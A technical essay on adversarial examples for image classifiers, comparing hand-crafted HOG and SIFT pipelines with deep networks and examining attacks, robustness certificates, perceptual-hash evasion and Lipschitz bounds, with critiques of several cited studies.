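# Hand-crafted features and exact inference versus deep networks: where guarantees against adversarial examples come from

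## What a robustness guarantee says, and the two kinds of classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "car" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Often the change is too small for a person to notice. A robustness guarantee is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the label of a given picture.

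For a long time, most vision systems worked in two stages. A human designer chose a set of measurements, such as how much edge there is in each direction, and a fairly simple learned rule turned those measurements into a label. Deep neural networks, which learn the measurements as well, have replaced these systems in most uses because they are far more accurate. But the older design looks easier to prove things about, because less of it is learned and mathematicians understand the learned part well. Whether this gives it guarantees that deep networks lack depends on what a guarantee has to cover.

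### Finding the small change

People were fooling learned classifiers well before deep learning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, date the first publication on such attacks to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. Deep image classifiers were surprising because such small edits to an image could fool them.

That finding came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r (in Euclidean length) that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to find an approximate solution. They found changes that fooled every network they tested, on every image they tried. On AlexNet,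 a leading network of the time, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks that the team had trained separately, some on different data.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for adversarial examples and a much faster attack. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then changing every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by εmn. Because n is large, the score can change a lot even when ε is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changing each by a single step (1/255) raises the score by nearly 600 times the average weight size.

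A deep network is not a weighted sum, but an attacker can treat it as one in the neighbourhood of a particular image. Let L(x, y) be the loss, the number that training drives down and that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the pixels tells the attacker which way to push each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step that way:

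x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

FGSM works, but measurements contradict the assumption used to explain it, that the network behaves like a weighted sum along the FGSM direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network is more non-linear along that direction than along a random one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, steps again, and whenever the total change exceeds the budget pulls the image back to the nearest allowed one:

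xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the pulling back. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, for instance, run ten steps of 2/255 from a random start, with a total budget of 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. The conjecture is reasonable, but they concede that there could be an isolated point with much higher loss that none of the runs found.

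Such attacks still succeed against the best commercial systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), altered images fooled ten frontier models that handle both images and text 77.1% of the time on average, although the attacker had no access to the models' internals.

### Features and heads

Any image classifier can be written as f(x) = h(φ(x)). The feature map φ turns pixels into a list of numbers, and the classifier head h turns those numbers into a label. Writing classifiers this way makes it easier to see where the two designs differ.

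The best-known hand-crafted feature map is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 for finding pedestrians. It works like this:

1. At each pixel, compute how fast the brightness changes and in which direction.
2. Divide the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and build a histogram of directions in each, with nine bins covering 0 to 180 degrees. Each pixel votes with the strength of its edge and splits the vote between the two nearest bins. An edge at 85 degrees gives a quarter of its vote to the bin centred on 70 and three quarters to the bin centred on 90.
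3. Group the cells into overlapping blocks of two by two and rescale the 36 numbers in each block by their overall size, so that a change in lighting contrast largely cancels out. This is block normalisation.
4. String all the blocks together. A pedestrian window has 7 × 15 = 105 blocks, which gives 3,780 numbers.

The usual head is a support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM computes a weighted sum of the 3,780 numbers, adds a constant and uses the sign of the result to choose the class. Training finds the weights that leave the widest margin between the classes. A kernel SVM compares the features with stored training examples and adds up the weighted similarities, which allows a curved boundary.

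In a deep network, φ is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets and sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). The final layer, which is the head, normally computes a weighted sum for each label. This is about as simple as the head of a HOG pipeline, so the two classifiers differ almost entirely in φ.

Keeping φ fixed while the head learns is not enough for robustness either. Szegedy's team froze a network with about a billion learned parameters, trained only a car detector on its last features, and still found adversarial examples for the detector. So if hand-crafted features help, it must be because of what the designer put in them.

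### What a certificate claims

Any guarantee needs a stated limit on the attacker. This limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, measured in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. All images within ε of an image x form the norm ball around x. The choice of norm matters because a guarantee in one norm may not cover changes allowed in another. In a 32 by 32 colour image, for example, a change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so a proof for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 does not cover that change.

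The quantity everyone would like to know is the minimum adversarial perturbation, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, write for a correctly classified image as

ε* = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

A certificate at budget ε is a proof that ε* is larger than ε. The certified radius at x is the largest budget for which a method can give this proof. A certificate covers one image and concerns only stability. If the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate at the stated budget.

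A verifier is a program that issues certificates. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual two criteria: a verifier is sound if every input it declares safe is safe, and complete if it declares every safe input safe. Only soundness makes a certificate a proof. Either criterion is trivial to meet alone. A verifier that never certifies anything is sound. One that runs PGD and declares the image safe when the attack fails is complete, because no attack can succeed on a safe image, but it is not sound.

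A successful attack of size s shows that ε* is at most s, and a certificate at radius r shows that ε* is more than r. For example, suppose a toy classifier with two pixels answers "yes" when the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 is positive. The image (0.6, 0.3) has a score of 1. An attacker who changes only the second pixel has to lower it by 0.25 to flip the answer. A crude verifier could bound the change in score by 3 + 4 = 7 times the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, and so certify any radius below 1/7, or about 0.14. The true ε* is 0.2, which the attacker reaches by changing both pixels in proportion to their weights. The verifier therefore can't prove that the image is safe at a budget of 0.17, and the one-pixel attack can't show that it is vulnerable at 0.22. The attack's upper bound and the verifier's lower bound meet only when both methods are exact.

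*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) frames the same problem in terms of scores. An image is certifiably robust if the correct label's smallest lead over each wrong label, anywhere in the ball, is positive. An attack evaluates the lead only at particular points and so overestimates this minimum, while an incomplete verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on it.

The same bracket applies to a whole test set. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates networks trained to resist attack, using 1,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One network, with 87.8 million parameters, classified 79.1% of the images correctly when they were clean, 55.6% after 100 steps of PGD, and 53.1% after AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Its robust error, the share of images that it misclassifies or that an allowed change can make it misclassify, is therefore at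 least 46.9% on this sample. It may be far higher, because an attack gives no upper bound. An upper bound has to come from a verifier. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound on the share that are robust.

### Exact about one input, or about all of them

Comparisons between old and new classifiers usually go wrong by confusing exact inference with exact verification. Exact inference means computing a model's own prediction or probability for one input without approximation. Exact verification means deciding, also without approximation, whether any input in the ball around that input gets a different label.

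A standard deep network already passes the first test. Its forward pass is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and cut-offs at zero, and the result is exact apart from rounding. A HOG pipeline with an SVM does the same in a different order. So exactly computable predictions do not distinguish the two designs.

Verification differs from running the classifier once because the ball contains so many images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a pixel value in the middle of its range can take nine values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 such values, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ allowed images. Nobody can run the classifier on each, however fast and exact a single run is. A verifier has to exploit the structure of the function instead, and only some structures allow this. Wang and colleagues find ε* in polynomial time for a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example.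 For ReLU networks the same problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it in polynomial time in the worst case. It is also NP-hard for ensembles of decision trees, even though a tree needs only a few comparisons to make a prediction.

### The case for the older design

The case for hand-crafted features is good when stated carefully. The feature map is fixed and short, so an analyst can work out once how it responds to a change in the pixels, and the answer holds for every classifier built on it. Hsain and colleagues found, using attacks computed on a neural network, that HOG did not wash out fine adversarial patterns, even though it pools edges into coarse histograms. The classifier head has few parameters. The linear pedestrian detector has 3,781, against tens of millions for a modern network, though the network has a much harder job. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so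 every local optimum is a global one. If the head is linear, there is also a formula for the worst case within a norm ball.

Some of these virtues may add less robustness than they seem to. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked plain linear classifiers of handwritten digits, and the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero was 0.062, about the same as for two small neural networks (0.058 and 0.065). Very strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small, raised the distortion needed to 0.14, but the classifier then had a 20% error rate on clean test images. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM at ε = 0.25, which is the true worst-case attack for such a model, raised the error to 99%. They wrote that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more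 capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images, which also counts against small models.

Being hard to fool and being easy to certify are separate properties, so this doesn't settle the matter. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier. It is trivial to certify because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has a closed formula, but if those distances are small, the certificates guarantee little. The hypothesis to test is therefore that fixed features with a simple head yield certificates that take little computation, are large enough to matter, and hold for the pixels an attacker controls and the program that actually runs. It could fail in three places.

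One difficulty is that the easy formula for a linear head describes changes to φ(x), while the attacker changes x. A guarantee therefore also requires showing how far a small change in the pixels can move the features. HOG features may move far, because block normalisation divides by the strength of the edges in the block. In a nearly flat patch of sky, a faint pattern can change the histogram a great deal.

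A linear classifier head is easy to verify, but it may not be accurate enough on HOG features. The heads people use to gain accuracy, such as kernel SVMs and tree ensembles, are harder to analyse.

A robustness proof may not hold for the deployed program, because such proofs normally assume arithmetic on real numbers, and computers round. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited this rounding to find adversarial examples inside the computed certified radius of linear classifiers, even though the certificates for these models are exact in real arithmetic.

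## Attacking classifiers built on hand-crafted features

A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, so trying an attack is the quickest first step in judging such a claim. Finding a counterexample may take seconds of computing, while a proof can take months of analysis. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because the attacker may have searched badly.

A failed attack can be misleading. Someone who tried only the ZO-signSGD attack on PhotoDNA would think it nearly unbreakable. PhotoDNA is a perceptual hash, a hand-designed function that turns an image into a short fingerprint that should barely change when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Companies use it to spot copies of known illegal images. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports results for six attacks that need no knowledge of how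 PhotoDNA works. ZO-signSGD pushed the fingerprint past a preset distance of 0.1 in 1% of attempts, NES in 18%, and SimBA in 100%.

### How to attack a fixed feature map

FGSM and PGD need to know how the classifier's score responds to each pixel. For a pipeline h(φ(x)), the chain rule gives

∇ₓ h(φ(x)) = J(x)ᵀ ∇h(φ(x))

where J(x) is a table of how fast each feature changes as each pixel changes. The head's part is easy. For a linear SVM, ∇h is just the list of weights, and a kernel SVM has a short formula for it. The difficulty is J, because a histogram looks like a sorting operation with no slope to follow.

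Chiu and Fritz (2015), in *See the Difference*, showed that HOG is differentiable almost everywhere. It computes edge strength and direction from brightness differences using a square root and an arctangent, both smooth wherever there is an edge. Because HOG splits each edge's vote between two bins, turning the edge by one degree moves only 5% of the vote from one bin to the next. The sums within cells are linear, and a small constant keeps the final rescaling from dividing by zero.

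To save computation, they rescaled the whole image at once and left out the overlapping blocks, though they note that the same scheme could include them. They wanted to reconstruct images from their HOG features and estimate the pose of objects. An attacker can use the same gradient and only has to change the goal from matching a set of features to lowering a score.

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, takes more work to attack than HOG. It first selects distinctive points in the image, then describes the patch around each one with a 4 by 4 grid of eight-bin direction histograms, which makes 128 numbers. The histograms can be differentiated much as in HOG, but the selection step cannot, because a point is either selected or not. Attackers usually replace that step with a smooth approximation, follow the approximation's gradient, and check the resulting image on the real pipeline.

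*A survey on Kornia* (2020), which describes a library of differentiable vision routines, demonstrates how gradient descent can alter two non-matching photographs so that SIFT matches them. The objective rewards detected points that line up in a chosen arrangement and descriptors that agree, and penalises changes to the original pixels. The resulting matches passed the geometric check that normally removes false ones. This was one example with visible changes, so it shows that gradients can be used to manipulate SIFT, but not how small a perturbation would be enough.

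An attacker who cannot differentiate the pipeline can query it instead, nudging pixels and keeping the changes that move the score in the desired direction. This is slow because estimating a full gradient takes at least one run per pixel. An attacker with no access to it can compute adversarial images for a neural network and hope they also fool the pipeline.

### Early attacks on support vector machines

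Attacks on simple classifiers predate the interest in HOG as a defence. Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded malware detectors for PDF files. Later, *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, by Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues, compared a linear SVM, a kernel SVM and a neural network on telling handwritten 3s from 8s. The attack picked a pixel at random, changed it slightly, and kept the change if the score moved towards the wrong answer. The linear SVM is the easiest of the three to analyse, but the attack fooled it in a median of 903 steps, compared with 1,699 for the kernel SVM and 1,911 for the neural network.

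Part of the reason was the choice of features. Pixels near the border of a digit image hardly ever vary, so training can give them arbitrary weights without raising the training error, and an attacker can then change those pixels. Dropping the low-variability pixels, which cut the features from 784 to 298, barely helped. Keeping only the 17 pixels that carried the most information about the label reduced the damage a lot. The linear SVM then held up better than the other two classifiers as the attacks grew, though attacks still worked and it was a little less accurate on clean images. This experiment supports the case for hand-crafted features only in showing that a designer's choice of features can make a classifier harder to fool.

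The clearest white-box result on hand-crafted features, as opposed to raw pixels, comes from image forensics. In *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2017) attacked SVM detectors that decide whether a photograph has been processed, and succeeded in every case. The attack also worked when they had trained their own copy of the SVM on different data.

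In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) attacked four detectors, one for a contrast adjustment and three for median filtering at different strengths. Each was a kernel SVM that used 686 SPAM features, which are computed by taking differences between neighbouring pixels, capping them at ±3 and counting how often each combination occurs. The detectors made no errors on the test data before the attack, but the attack fooled each of them on all 600 test images.

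A SPAM vector cannot be converted back into an image, and pixel values must stay whole numbers, so the attack could not use ordinary gradient descent. Instead, it estimates the gradient of the SVM's output with respect to the pixels and changes a fifth of the pixels in each round. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) points out that an attack on the pixels does not require invertible features. The attack took about two hours per image on a four-core computer. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was between 54.5 and 56.8 decibels, which is equivalent to changing between about one pixel in seven and one in four by a single grey level.

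The attack defeated the detectors almost completely, but their task was unusually delicate. Median filtering leaves only faint statistical traces, which are easier to erase than it is to make a classifier mistake a car for a frog. The result shows that fixed features, hard counting steps and a well-understood head don't stop a patient attacker, but it doesn't give the budget at which a HOG object classifier would fail. For direct attacks on HOG, Hsain and colleagues cite work by Mohammed and colleagues (2025) on diagnosing orthopaedic disease, which found substantial vulnerability.

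As a defence, Chen and colleagues proposed training the detector on a random subset of the features and keeping the subset secret. With 20 of the 686 features, an attack designed against the full set let between 29% and 59% of the manipulated images escape two of the detectors, depending on how far past the decision boundary the attacker pushed. Without an attack, those detectors missed at most 1.3%. The defence improves on the 100% escape rate under attack when the detector uses all the features, but it assumes the attacker doesn't know the subset and can't query the detector.

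### Perceptual hashes

A hash-matching system is a nearest-neighbour classifier on a designed feature map, so PhotoDNA's failure is relevant here. PDQ and NeuralHash did better in the same tests. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* concludes that both could count as robust to evasion if the attacker has realistic limits on queries and visible distortion. For PDQ, attacks that had to change the hash by a distance of 0.2 or 0.3 distorted the images too much to count as successful evasions.

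The comparison included two hand-designed hashes, one of them PDQ, and a neural network, NeuralHash. One of the hand-designed hashes failed, while the other and NeuralHash held up, so whether a human designed the features does not explain the difference.

PDQ's good result also depends on the attacker's goal. Evasion means changing an image until it no longer matches its own record. An attacker may instead want a collision, an image whose hash matches that of an unrelated picture. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reports that Prokos and colleagues used approximate gradients to produce such collisions for both PhotoDNA and PDQ.

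Collisions matter for any pipeline that computes features φ(x) and passes them to a head h. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) notes that a collision created early in the hashing pipeline carries through to the final hash, whatever the later steps are. Similarly, if an attacker finds an allowed image x′ with the same features as an image z from another class, then h(φ(x′)) = h(φ(z)) for every head h, so no proof about the head can rule out such a collision.

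### Images made on a network, tested on HOG

In January 2026, Hsain and colleagues ran the most systematic test of HOG, using only transfer attacks. They fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network, to 89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, computed FGSM and PGD changes against VGG16, converted the altered photographs to greyscale and extracted HOG features. They gave these features to classifiers trained only on features from unaltered photographs.

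The five classifiers were nearest neighbours (a vote among the three most similar training images), a decision tree of depth 10, a linear SVM, a kernel SVM, and a shallow neural network with two hidden layers. Seven of the eight HOG settings differed in cell size (6, 8 or 10 pixels), number of direction bins (3, 6 or 9) and block size (1, 2 or 3 cells a side). The eighth repeated the baseline setting with a budget of 8/255 instead of 4/255.

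The table gives accuracy in per cent for the baseline, which has 8-pixel cells, six bins and single-cell blocks. The cross-validation column gives accuracy on clean held-out images, measured while tuning the four classical models.

| Classifier | Cross-validation | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 13.9 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 14.9 |
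| Linear SVM | 41.3 | 42.0 | 32.5 | 27.4 | 17.7 |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4 | 74.3 | 43.2 | 31.0 | 13.2 |
| Shallow network | – | 48.5 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 17.8 |

At 8/255, the kernel SVM's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Across all settings at 4/255, FGSM reduced the classical models' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its clean value. The smallest loss was for nearest neighbours with three-cell blocks, and the largest was for the kernel SVM with six-pixel cells. The VGG16 images reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline, from 90% to 77%. This relative loss of 14.4% was smaller than that of every HOG classifier.

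Larger blocks seemed to help. With blocks of three cells a side instead of one, the kernel SVM's accuracy under FGSM rose from 31.0% to 59.8%, and that of nearest neighbours from 30.4% to 59.7%. Hsain and colleagues think that normalising over a wider area averages out fine patterns. However, the decision tree's relative loss grew from 41% to 51%, which contradicts their statement that larger blocks consistently improved accuracy under attack.

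FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD did in all 40 comparisons. On VGG16 itself, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 1% accuracy compared with about 18% after FGSM. The paper suggests that PGD's repeated steps exploit details peculiar to VGG16, which HOG then discards. That may be right, but the reversal isn't peculiar to hand-crafted features, because AlexNet also had lower accuracy under FGSM (77%) than under PGD (83%). Tests that rely on transferred examples should therefore include weak attacks as well as strong ones.

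### How much of the result survives

The clean accuracies look too high. With the same features, the kernel SVM scores 74.3% in the main results but 33.4% in cross-validation, apparently because Hsain and colleagues measured accuracy in the main results on the training images and on attacked versions of them.

The effect is easiest to see for nearest neighbours. A clean training image is its own closest match, so one of its three votes is already correct. An attacked copy still has its clean original among the stored examples, often very close by. The experiment therefore largely measures whether the original is still among the attacked copy's nearest neighbours. Under FGSM the classifier scored 30.4%, which is higher than its 26.9% on clean images outside the training set. The benefit of larger blocks is doubtful for the same reason, since they raise the number of features from 384 to 1,944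 and make it easier for these models to memorise the training images.

The experiments have smaller problems too. They used one surrogate network and were not repeated with different random seeds. The baseline and the 8/255 setting happen to have identical clean data, yet the shallow network scored 48.5% on one and 42.0% on the other, which gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. The experiments also didn't compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, so some of the loss may be due to sensitivity to noise. FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by the full budget, which would fit that explanation.

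As evidence that the changes were imperceptible, the paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and attacked images at 8/255. This is hard to reconcile with the stated budget, because changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can't bring the similarity below about 0.998 for a picture of ordinary brightness. Either the 0.83 was computed on something other than raw pixels, or the images changed by more than 8/255.

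The linear SVM's result is the most reliable. Its clean accuracy (42.0%) is almost the same as in cross-validation (41.3%), so memorisation can't explain much of the result. It lost 35% of its accuracy at 4/255 and 57% at 8/255. In each of the seven settings at 4/255, it lost between a quarter and two fifths. If the budget is as stated, its robust error at 4/255 on these images is at least 72.6%, although more than half of that is error on clean images.

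The study used only one surrogate and no white-box attack. This does not weaken the conclusion, because a better attack could only raise the robust error, but it does rule out a fair comparison with deep networks. VGG16 fell to 1% under an attack computed on VGG16 itself, while no attack was computed on HOG. I would also discount the claim that vulnerability is "a fundamental property of image classification systems", because it rests on one dataset and one kind of feature.

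### Systems that report a benefit

Other researchers have added HOG or SIFT features to deep networks and found the combined models harder to fool. The strength of any such finding depends on whether the attacker knew about the added features.

*Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023) describes a system that identifies 200 species of bird. Deep networks classify the whole bird and parts such as the beak and wing. If these predictions differ, random forests (large sets of decision trees that vote) make a further prediction from HOG and SIFT features of each part. The system labelled 76.4% of clean images correctly, against 57.4% for ResNet50, a standard network. Under an iterative attack with a nominal budget of 18, the system's accuracy was 61.2% and ResNet50's was 13.1%.

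Siddique and colleagues computed every adversarial image on ResNet50, so the attack was white-box for ResNet50 but at best partly white-box for their own system, whose defence the attacker did not know. A fairer comparison is with the other networks, which also faced images made for ResNet50. Under that attack, VGG kept 84% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet 82%, both without hand-crafted features, while the new system kept 80%. The new system did keep a larger share under FGSM with a budget of 50 (54%, against 45% for AlexNet and 32% for VGG). Even there the cause is unclear, because the system also has a dozen extra deep networks and training labels for each body part, and Siddique and colleagues themselves credit the architecture.

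He, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in *SIFT-Graph*, where they describe the attacker as having full access to the model. Their system links each SIFT point to its five nearest neighbours, summarises the graph with a small neural network, and combines the summary with the output of an ordinary image network. With a vision transformer as the image network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.0056 (about one and a half grey levels) was 41.1% with SIFT and 4.1% without.

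The gain shrinks quickly as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.0316 (about 8/255), accuracy was 2.8% with the transformer and 0.7% with ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adding SIFT to the transformer lowered accuracy at the two smallest budgets (from 34.7% to 29.3% at 0.001), although He and colleagues write that robustness improved at every level.

He and colleagues also don't explain how the attack gets a gradient through SIFT, or how many steps PGD took. Ordinary SIFT code provides no gradient. If theirs didn't either, PGD used gradients only from the image network and treated the SIFT half as fixed, and much of the reported robustness could come from the missing gradient. They know this risk, since they cite criticism of earlier defences that hid gradients and then fell to stronger attacks. A convincing test would run PGD through a differentiable version of SIFT, then check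 the resulting images on the classifier with the original SIFT.

Until someone runs that test, 41.1% is only the accuracy under one particular attack, not a guarantee. He and colleagues write that when an image changes slightly, its SIFT descriptors move much less than its pixels do, which is the kind of property that could provide a guarantee. They support this by saying that the descriptors stay fairly stable in practice, and they illustrate it with pictures under random noise. But an attacker doesn't choose changes at random, so this is little evidence about the worst allowed change.

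## Carrying a bound from pixels to features

A proof about a classifier head, such as one based on the margin of an SVM, covers only a region around the feature vector φ(x), so an analyst also needs a limit on how far a small change in the pixels can move φ(x). The claim by He and colleagues that SIFT descriptors move much less than pixels would be valuable if it held for the worst allowed change.

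### The composition rule

The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. Suppose φ has Lipschitz constant L, so that for any two images

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

and suppose the head gives the same label to every feature vector within r of φ(x). If the attacker moves the image by at most r/L, the features move by at most r and the label stays the same. The image is therefore safe within r/L. With r = 0.6 and L = 4, that is 0.15.

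L has to relate the norm used for r to the norm used for the budget. For example, r might be a Euclidean distance between feature vectors and the budget an ℓ∞ limit on pixels.

An image may be safe against perturbations well beyond r/L, because L is set by the worst pair of images anywhere, and the direction in which the features move most may not lead towards the decision boundary. A smaller constant proved for the neighbourhood of one image can replace L there, as long as the resulting radius stays inside that neighbourhood.

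When a feature map consists of several steps, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole map. Brau and colleagues describe this method as simple for neural networks and say it takes little computation, but that the resulting bound is usually far too pessimistic. For HOG, too, the product is easy to compute but usually far too pessimistic.

### HOG at a budget of 4/255

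HOG begins with differences in brightness. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, found that a very simple filter was good enough, one that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour and does the same vertically. On a scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise one neighbour by 0.0157 and lower the other by as much, so each difference can change by about 0.031. The horizontal and vertical differences at a pixel use different neighbours, so the attacker can change them independently and move the gradient (the pair of differences) by up to 0.031 × √2, or about 0.044.

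How far this turns the gradient depends on the gradient's length. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) uses the angle of a two-number vector as an example. A push of size ε turns a vector of length ℓ by at most arcsin(ε/ℓ) if ℓ is at least ε, and can make it point in any direction if ℓ is smaller.

A gradient of length 0.5 is a strong edge, where brightness changes by half its full range across two pixels. The attacker can turn it by at most arcsin(0.044/0.5), or about 5 degrees. A gradient of length 0.02 is a change of about five grey levels. The attacker can change each component by 0.031, which is enough to point this gradient in any direction.

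Up to this stage, the faint gradients do little harm, because a faint gradient adds only a small vote whatever its direction. With soft binning, which splits each vote between the two nearest bins, a change in a gradient changes its votes by at most about 4.1 times as much, however faint the gradient is. The 5-degree turn of the strong edge moves a quarter of its vote into the next bin.

Block normalisation removes this protection. In a patch of sky that brightens by one grey level every two rows, every vertical difference is 1/255, so the votes from a cell's 64 pixels all go to the same bin and add up to 0.25. The attacker then adds vertical stripes by brightening two columns by 4/255, darkening the next two by 4/255, and repeating the pattern. Every horizontal difference becomes plus or minus 8/255. HOG treats opposite directions as the same, so these differences don't cancel, and the cell's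 votes now add up to 2.0, nearly all from the stripes. That is still small compared with the total of 8 from a cell with 16 pixels on a strong edge.

But normalisation divides each block's feature vector by its own length. If the whole block is sky, the attack changes its normalised features from one vector of length 1 to a perpendicular one, a distance of √2 (about 1.41). No two normalised blocks can be further apart, because their entries are never negative. If one cell in the block contained a strong edge, the stripes would hardly change the normalised features, because the block's length before normalisation would be much larger.

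Treating each gradient separately gives a sound bound but overstates what the attacker can do, because each pixel value enters four gradients and the attacker cannot turn all the gradients independently. The stripes show that the danger is still real in flat regions.

### Soft binning and the normalisation constant

Some programs use hard binning, which gives each vote entirely to one bin. Savc (2015) wrote to a developers' mailing list that the HOG code in scikit-image, a Python image-processing library, seemed to lack interpolation between bins (*Improving HoG*).

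Hard binning makes the feature map discontinuous. With bins 20 degrees wide and a boundary at 80 degrees, turning a gradient from 79.9 to 80.1 degrees moves its whole vote to the next bin. However small the budget, some image has a gradient close enough to a boundary for its vote to switch bins, so no finite L exists and the composition rule gives no bound. At a budget of 4/255 this affects strong edges too, since half of all directions lie within 5 degrees of a boundary. Other kinds of certificate are still possible. For example, an analyst could list the bins that each pixel's vote can reach within the budget and add up the worst case.

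Soft binning makes L finite, but its size depends on the constant c in the normalisation formula v / √(‖v‖² + c²), where v is the block's list of votes. The constant prevents division by zero and limits how much the formula can magnify a change, to a factor of 1/c. A copy of scikit-image's source code hosted by Farmonaut sets c to 0.00001, so the formula can magnify a change by a factor of up to 100,000.

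In a soft-binned HOG with this constant, taking differences magnifies a change in Euclidean norm by at most 2.8, voting by at most 4.1, and summing over the 64 pixels of a cell by at most 8. Multiplied together, these give a bound of about 93, which normalisation raises to 9.3 million. A head that is safe within 0.6 of the features would then give a certified radius of 0.00000006. Averaging the votes in each cell instead of summing them would make the radius 64 times larger, which is still only a thousandth of a grey level on a single pixel.

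Common design choices make the bound worse. scikit-image's *Histogram of Oriented Gradients* explains that each cell appears several times in the final vector, with different normalisations. With four copies, the features can move twice as far. The code also offers a variant, L2-Hys, that normalises the block, caps every entry at 0.2 and normalises again. On an almost perfectly flat patch, the two divisions compound and raise the factor from 100,000 to 10 billion.

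A larger c lowers the constant but makes HOG features depend more on contrast, which normalisation is meant to prevent. A pedestrian in fog produces faint gradients, as the sky does, so a large c would shrink the features of both towards zero. With c = 5, the constant for the whole map falls from 9.3 million to about 19, and the stripes move a sky block of four cells by about 0.51 instead of 1.41. Even with a constant of 19, a safe distance of 0.6 in the features gives a certified radius of only 0.03, whereas changing every pixel of a 64 by 64 greyscale image by 4/255 moves the image by a distance of 1.0.

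These figures are worst cases over all images. The bound could be much tighter for a picture with strong edges in every block, but many photographs contain some sky, wall or road, where edges are weak.

### SIFT, and the missing certificate

SIFT also builds normalised histograms of directions, so it has the same problems, and its selection of keypoints adds a harder one. The detector keeps a point if a filtered version of the image has a strong enough peak there. When a peak is barely strong enough, or two neighbouring candidates are almost tied, a tiny change in the pixels can delete the keypoint or move it. A moved keypoint gets a descriptor of a different patch, so all 128 numbers in the descriptor may change. If the number of keypoints changes, the analyst also has to define a distance between feature sets of different sizes.

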